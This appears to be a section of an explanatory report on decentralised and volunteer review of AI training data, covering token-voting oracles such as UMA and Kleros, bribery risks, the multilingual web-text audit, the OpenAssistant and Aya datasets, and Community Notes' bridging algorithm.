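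This method takes little reviewing work because people look closely only at disputed answers. It works best when someone stands to lose money from a false answer and so checks it. Nobody has that reason to check an ordinary item of training data, so most bad items would go unchallenged. A review network could use the method for claims about a whole dataset, such as its measured error rate, but it would still need to pay people to read a random sample.

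UMA is best known for settling bets on the prediction market Polymarket, and some of its decisions have been controversial. In March 2025, token holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not yet signed one. About $7 million had been traded on the question. According to press reports, one large holder cast around a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

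A few months later, token holders decided that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not worn a suit, although many news outlets had described his outfit as one. People had traded more than $200 million on that question. The problem this time was that the voters had no agreed definition of a suit, so even honest token holders could not have given a reliable answer. Reviewers likewise cannot agree on what counts as a "needless warning" without a clear guideline.

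UMA then moved to let only those on an approved list propose answers for Polymarket. This probably reduced careless proposals, but it also gave whoever maintains the list control over this step.

### Bribes that may cost nothing

A bribe can be cheap when a system pays people for agreeing with the majority. Suppose a supplier wants a panel to accept a bad batch. It promises to pay every reviewer who votes "accept" and ends up in the minority slightly more than she would have earned by voting honestly. A reviewer is then better off accepting the batch whichever side wins. If most reviewers accept it, the network rewards her and the supplier pays nothing. If most reject it, the supplier pays her.

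If all the reviewers reason this way, the batch passes and the supplier pays nothing, because no reviewer is in the minority. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described this attack in 2015. It works only if reviewers believe the supplier's promise to pay, and the supplier could convince them by putting the money in a smart contract.

Commit-reveal offers no protection against bribery, since every vote eventually becomes public. Some voting systems use encryption to prevent voters from proving how they voted, which makes a bribe harder to enforce, but these systems usually depend on an operator to keep the votes secret. Appeals also help, because the supplier has to offer bribes to each larger panel. The most direct defence is to pay reviewers according to trusted checks made after the vote, rather than the majority's opinion, so that reviewers in a false majority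 earn nothing.

An attacker can also buy enough tokens to control the vote. Token systems are usually safe only if this costs more than a false result is worth. It can take well under half of all tokens when many holders do not vote, and the attacker may be able to sell the tokens afterwards. For training data, a false result could be worth a supplier's entire contract, while a new network's tokens might be worth very little.

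Huang and colleagues propose a maximum stake to prevent wealthy participants from dominating TRUST. The limit would have to apply to people rather than accounts, which brings back the need for a reliable identity check.

### What stays in one party's hands

All these designs spread the vote among several people, but each leaves other functions with one party or a small group.

| Design | Who decides an item | What reviewers risk | How a dispute ends | What remains central |
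|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST annotation | Three to five people who claim the task | Tokens and reputation | Human experts decide | The developer chooses the items and sets the standard |
| Sapien in 2026 | A panel from a source the customer chooses | Tokens on some projects | The panel's consensus stands | The customer writes the standard, and Sapien runs the service |
| Kleros | Randomly drawn token holders | Tokens | Larger panels hear appeals | Large holders have more influence over cases and rules |
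| UMA | Nobody, unless someone objects | A bond, or tokens in a vote | All token holders may vote | Large holders can dominate the final vote |

Sapien showed in March 2026 how much control a company can keep over a token-based network. To prepare for its new system, it retired the app people used for their work. Workers lost access to tasks at once and had from 5 to 11 March to report payments they were still owed. They could still withdraw their stakes, but Sapien warned that it might not consider later payment claims. Although the blockchain could preserve old verdicts, workers depended on Sapien for new tasks and payment.

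TRUST could face a similar problem. The code of its smart contracts can be updated to fix mistakes, but whoever controls the updates can also change the voting and payment rules. In the 2026 paper's design, token holders decide on the rules, with power in proportion to their stakes. The paper is inconsistent about who may run the system. It describes an open network that anyone can join, a blockchain that only approved computers can maintain, and a deployment on Ethereum, which is public. If TRUST used the approved computers, whoever approved them could stop the review.

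## What volunteer and public review networks have achieved

Large groups of volunteers have reviewed training data without deposits, tokens or blockchains. Their projects worked with public data and offer the best practical evidence of what scattered reviewers can find. Community Notes, a much larger network on the social media site X, reviews public claims instead of training data, but a data-review network could borrow its way of counting votes.

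### An audit of web text in many languages

The closest precedent for a decentralised data review is *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an audit of five datasets of web text. Software gathers this kind of text and sorts it by language, and developers use it to train translation systems and language models. The researchers recruited 51 volunteers from language technology, who between them knew about 70 languages well, to read samples from the datasets.

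Two of the datasets, OSCAR and mC4, contain text in one language at a time. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, pair sentences with their translations. Each dataset is divided into collections by language, and the volunteers audited 205 of these collections. They read 100 random lines from each, or every line if there were fewer, for a total of about 21,000 lines. Each line was labelled by one person.

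The organisers favoured the smallest collections and languages for which they could find speakers, so the results do not describe a typical language in each dataset. Within a collection, a sample of 100 lines gives a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. If all 100 lines are bad, reviewers can be fairly confident that less than 3 per cent of the collection is usable. A sample of this size is enough to identify a collection that is mostly rubbish, but not to find a few planted documents.

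The volunteers chose among six labels. Three were for correct lines: natural sentences, very short phrases, and boilerplate such as reference numbers. The others were for wrong translations, text in the wrong language, and strings that were not language. Volunteers also flagged offensive and pornographic text. The organisers asked them to forgive small translation mistakes, so the results are more likely to overstate quality than understate it.

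| Dataset | Collections audited | Correct lines, counting every language equally | Correct lines, weighting languages by size | Collections less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The volunteers found no correct lines in 15 of the 205 collections. Seven of these were small parts of OSCAR with 1 to 86 lines each. But another, CCAligned's collection of English sentences paired with Arabic in Latin letters, has 5.6 million pairs. Of the 100 pairs sampled from it, 96 contained something that was not language. Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

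Most of these faults had gone unreported, and the two middle columns of the table help to explain why. A random line from mC4 has a 63 per cent chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, and the data in all eight is nearly perfect. Developers had also tested these datasets mainly on widely spoken languages. Sampling each language separately revealed the faults, which an overall average had obscured.

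The faults probably affected the models that developers trained on this text. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their results with the performance of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. Across 21 languages, translation quality correlated with the share of correct lines (0.44) and with the size of the collection (0.66). It correlated most strongly (0.73) with the product of the two, which estimates the number of correct lines. These figures are rough because they cover so few languages, and they do not prove that bad data caused bad translations.

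### Reviewing a language without speaking it

The organisers could not find speakers of some languages, so volunteers checked those using dictionaries and web searches. This worked better than one might expect, because anyone can recognise gibberish or the wrong alphabet. Searching for a sentence also often leads to the page it came from, which may name the language. Mismatched numbers and names reveal false translations. For example, an English sentence about Boris Johnson was paired with a Dutch sentence about Mark Rutte because both named a country's prime minister.

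In one test, people who did not know a language relabelled samples that proficient speakers had already judged. They chose the same label as the proficient speakers, out of six, 98 per cent of the time on the OSCAR dataset but only 66 per cent of the time on CCAligned. On CCAligned, the two groups agreed on whether a line was correct 79 per cent of the time.

Some of the non-speakers' high scores are weak evidence that they can judge translations. They matched the experts on 92 per cent of CCAligned's Javanese lines, but only 5 per cent of those lines were correct, so someone who rejected every line unread would have scored about 95 per cent. Turkish is a better test because 45 per cent of its lines were correct, and non-speakers scored 64 per cent on it. Non-speakers are therefore useful for finding collections that are obviously broken, but a network should leave finer judgements about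 translation to people who know the language.

Reviewing 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours. Good text in an unfamiliar language took longest, because a volunteer could not dismiss it at a glance. Software could not replace the volunteers. When Kreutzer and colleagues used a strong language detector to clean the worst parts of CCAligned, the typical share of lines in the right languages rose from 14 to 44 per cent, but the detector also discarded more than three quarters of the lines it should have kept.

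A small group of organisers chose the languages and defined the labels. Several of them worked at Google, which had built mC4. This matters less than it would in a private audit, because the datasets and the volunteers' labels are public and anyone can repeat the work. The volunteers could advise the datasets' owners to document known problems and not to release collections with almost no text in the stated language, but they had no power to correct or withdraw a faulty collection themselves.

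### Two datasets that volunteers wrote and reviewed

Volunteers have also produced training data and reviewed one another's work. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of conversations in which people played both the user and the chatbot. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of questions and answers by fluent speakers of 65 languages, most of which had little such data.

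| | OpenAssistant | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | More than 13,500 | 2,997 registered |
| Size | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | 204,114 question-answer pairs in 65 languages |
| Who reviews | Three other volunteers per message | Other volunteers working in the same language |
| Reward | Points and a public ranking | Points, a public ranking and small gifts |
| Men | 89.1% of survey respondents | 68.1% of registered users |
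| Age | Median of 26 among survey respondents | More than two thirds aged 18 to 35 |

OpenAssistant divided the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening question, others replied, and the conversation branched as people added alternative answers. Volunteers could pick a kind of task or let the software choose one at random, with more weight on whatever was in short supply.

Three reviewers then judged each message for spam, breaches of the guidelines and quality. The software accepted messages with a score of at least 0.6. If that score is the share of reviewers who approved, two approvals out of three were enough. Three independent reviewers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would then reach the right verdict 78 per cent of the time.

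Volunteers also ranked competing answers, and the project merged conflicting rankings using a method called *ranked pairs*. The method accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose two people rank three answers A, B, C, and a third person ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, and two of the three prefer A to B, so the merged order is A, B, C. With only three rankings, a circular result (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) is always a tie, because each preference wins by two votes to one and none is stronger than the others. A network that expects close contests therefore needs more than three rankings.

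Moderators could delete any message, or everything one person had written, at their own discretion. They found suspects through the "Trollboard", a private list that ranked users by how many complaints and negative ratings they had received. LAION, a German non-profit, acted as the website's legal contact, so an organisation was answerable for the network.

The review removed some unpleasant material. Deleted messages had an average obscenity score of 1.97 per cent on an automatic detector, compared with 0.57 per cent for the messages that remained. For sexual content, the averages were 1.39 and 0.18 per cent. These scores do not measure whether reviewers caught factual errors, which were one possible reason for deleting a polite message.

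Some OpenAssistant contributors also pasted in text from ChatGPT. The project banned people who did this and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some of this text remained. Contributors could evade the search by deleting those phrases.

On standard tests, training on the conversations modestly raised the average score of Falcon-40B, an open language model, from 72.3 to 74.0. The paper reports consistent improvements, but the score of a smaller model, Pythia-12B, fell slightly, from 60.33 to 60.28. The tests consisted largely of reading and general-knowledge questions, so they were not a close check on the quality of the conversations.

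In Aya, one person wrote a question and answer, another could edit them, and a third could judge the edit. Halfway through the year-long project, the organisers introduced the Aya Score and displayed it in the public ranking. The score was the average of the ratings each contributor received from others working in the same language.

Contributions then increased and answers became longer. The guidelines had asked people to turn short answers into full sentences, and editors earned extra points for changing a question or an answer. Edited answers were 25 per cent longer on average. Reviewers also approved longer items slightly more often (a correlation of 0.27). Singh and colleagues regard the extra length as an improvement, and in many cases it probably was. But these incentives also rewarded padding answers that were already complete, and a model trained on padded answers could learn to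 pad its own.

Reviewers approved about 81 per cent of the pairs that Aya's volunteers had written, compared with 50 per cent of those from xP3, an earlier multilingual dataset. The difference reflects the volunteers' opinion of their own community's work. Neither project's figures show how often its reviewers were right, which a few hundred gold questions (items with known correct answers) would have measured directly.

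### A few people did much of the work

In both OpenAssistant and Aya, a small share of the thousands of volunteers did much of the work. A few enthusiasts supplied a large part of OpenAssistant's messages. The average Aya contributor was active for five days. Half of Aya's languages had 15 or fewer contributors, and in 12 languages five people or fewer wrote everything.

Zulu and Sindhi had only one contributor each for writing and editing, so nobody else could correct that person's work at the editing stage. Another volunteer made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, equivalent to 1.8 per cent of the final dataset, but misunderstood the task and submitted a passage of text as the question and its continuation as the answer. The volunteer probably acted in good faith, and a check of the first 20 submissions would have caught the mistake.

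A network could prevent this by limiting how much one person contributes or reviews before others have checked a sample, but in small languages a strict limit might leave nobody to do the work. Publishing the number of active reviewers for each language would be more honest, since it would show users that a Sindhi item had less checking than an English one.

Volunteers can also stop contributing for reasons unrelated to the project. Aya's Burmese group began with 35 people, but its contributions ended suddenly as the civil war in Myanmar spread. The coordinator for Armenian left because of a conflict in Armenia. Recruiting reviewers in several countries would help with Arabic or Spanish, but it is much harder for a language whose speakers mostly live in one place.

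OpenAssistant's volunteers were mostly young men, which matters more when reviewers judge preferences than when they check facts. If 89.1 per cent of a network's reviewers were men and the rest were women, it could give each woman's vote more weight so that the two groups counted equally. But a thousand reviewers weighted this way would give only about as much precision as 390 drawn evenly from both groups. Reweighting also assumes that the women who volunteered think like those who did not. The size of OpenAssistant's imbalance is uncertain too, because its figures come from 270 people who answered a survey on Discord, a chat service.

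### How Community Notes looks for agreement

X's Community Notes is the largest public test of a voting rule designed for people who disagree. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, an approach known as *bridging*.

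Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the method under the programme's original name. They use *matrix factorisation*, which summarises a huge, mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each note. A rating counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the model predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

*r* = μ + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *iᵤ* is how generously this user rates notes. The numbers *fᵤ* and *fₙ* place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, *iₙ*, is the support for the note that viewpoint and generosity do not explain. X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

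The software infers the viewpoints from who agrees with whom, and the resulting scale usually matches political orientation. It chooses all these numbers together to keep both the prediction errors and a penalty for large numbers small. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each *i*, but only 0.03 times the square of each *f*. The model therefore attributes support to shared viewpoints where it can, and *iₙ* becomes large only when shared viewpoints don't explain the support.

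For a small example, suppose each rater's viewpoint is already known to be +1 or −1, and that μ + *iᵤ* is 0.2 for everyone. For a single note, the software then has to find the *iₙ* and *fₙ* that minimise

average of (rating − 0.2 − *iₙ* − *fᵤfₙ*)² + 0.15*iₙ*² + 0.03*fₙ*²

Three notes with six ratings each give very different results:

| Note | Ratings | *iₙ* | *fₙ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three people on each side rate it helpful | 0.70 | 0 |
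| B | Six people on one side rate it helpful, and nobody on the other side rates it | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| C | Three people on one side rate it helpful, and three on the other rate it not helpful | 0.26 | 0.49 |

For note A, viewpoint doesn't explain any of the ratings, so *fₙ* is zero and *iₙ* is 0.8/1.15, or 0.70. For note B, either *fₙ* or *iₙ* could explain the ratings. Because the penalty on *fₙ* is a fifth as large as the penalty on *iₙ*, the software makes *fₙ* five times as big as *iₙ*, which leaves *iₙ* at 0.8/6.15, or 0.13. Everyone who rated A and B found them helpful, so a majority vote would treat the two notes alike.

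Under the original rule, a note needed at least five ratings. X showed it if *iₙ* was at least 0.40 and marked it "not helpful" if *iₙ* was −0.08 or less. Notes in between needed more ratings. X would therefore have shown note A and waited for more ratings on B and C. X now also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, so note A would need two more.

The original system ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it excluded people whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66 per cent of the time, along with people who had written poorly rated notes. This removed about half of the raters. Like paying reviewers to agree with the majority, this filter can penalise people who notice what others miss.

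### What Community Notes has achieved

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter (now X), tested the notes in surveys of its users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by matrix factorisation were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that at least 84 per cent of raters had called helpful, the reduction was 22 per cent. Twitter used this survey to choose among several methods, so chance probably inflated the winning method's result somewhat. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was 26 per cent.

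In a separate experiment on the site, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the posts. These effects are substantial, but they measure how well notes persuade people, which a convincing false note could also do. Broad agreement is some evidence that a note is accurate, but it does not replace checking the note's sources.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X was showing 7.9 per cent of the 1.85 million notes contributors had written by January 2025. X had marked 4.0 per cent as not helpful, and the other 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings. Contributors had cast 126.9 million ratings, or about 875 for every note on display.

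Some of this caution is deliberate, because the designers considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one. However, X fixes a note's status after two weeks, so an accurate note that one side dislikes may never appear.

Community Notes could reach decisions faster by giving more weight to good raters. Its current model adjusts for raters' viewpoints but otherwise gives them equal influence on a note's score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes estimating how closely each person's ratings match the quality of notes, much as Dawid-Skene estimates reviewers' accuracy. In a test on ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy on widely seen notes.

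Organised groups can still distort the results. Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work on Community Notes, found in simulations that a small number of coordinated accounts could lift some lower-quality notes above the core model's threshold. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) examines how a minority could keep helpful notes hidden by deliberately marking them down.

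X has several defences beyond the core model. It looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. After the simulations, it added a check based on ratings it had requested from contributors. X does not show a note that scores very differently among these contributors than among everyone who chose to rate it. This gives some of the protection of random assignment while still letting people rate whatever they like.

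Community Notes is centralised by the standard set out in the first section, because X could shut it down at any time. X also runs the website, admits contributors, sets the thresholds and can change the rules. But it publishes the code and the ratings, with a delay of 48 hours, so outsiders can recalculate a note's score and find weaknesses. They can check more of the work behind Community Notes than they can with most commercial data reviews.

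Other companies have copied the idea. Meta uses a similar algorithm and has ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States, while TikTok and Google have introduced their own notes.

### What would work for training data

Bridging suits questions of value, such as whether a chatbot's answer contains too many warnings. If reviewers from both sides of a real divide accept an answer, a developer has better grounds for using it than if a bare majority had accepted it. The method is less suited to questions of fact, because both sides can make the same mistake.

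Reviewers of training data may also divide along different lines from Community Notes contributors, and along more than one. Community Notes uses a single scale, and Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second barely improved its predictions. More scales could help with training data, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the software may then look for agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style.

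Cost is a bigger obstacle, because the bridging model needs many ratings from each person to estimate that person's viewpoint, and enough ratings of each item to separate quality from viewpoint. OpenAssistant collected three reviews per message, fewer than Community Notes' original minimum of five. A network could reserve bridging, like appeals, for disputed guidelines. It would also need a policy for undecided items. X loses little by leaving a note unpublished, but a developer that discarded nine tenths of its data would have to buy far more.

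The audience is the hardest part of a public review network to reproduce when auditing private training data, because nobody comes across that data by chance. Millions of people may see a misleading post, and some will know the subject or feel annoyed enough to look for evidence. They bring the worst cases to the network's attention without anyone assigning them.

Volunteers may also be less willing to check a company's confidential rankings. Many of Aya's contributors wanted their languages to have a place in new technology, and everyone could use the finished data. A developer with private data would probably have to pay its reviewers, or else attract volunteers by publishing at least part of the data.
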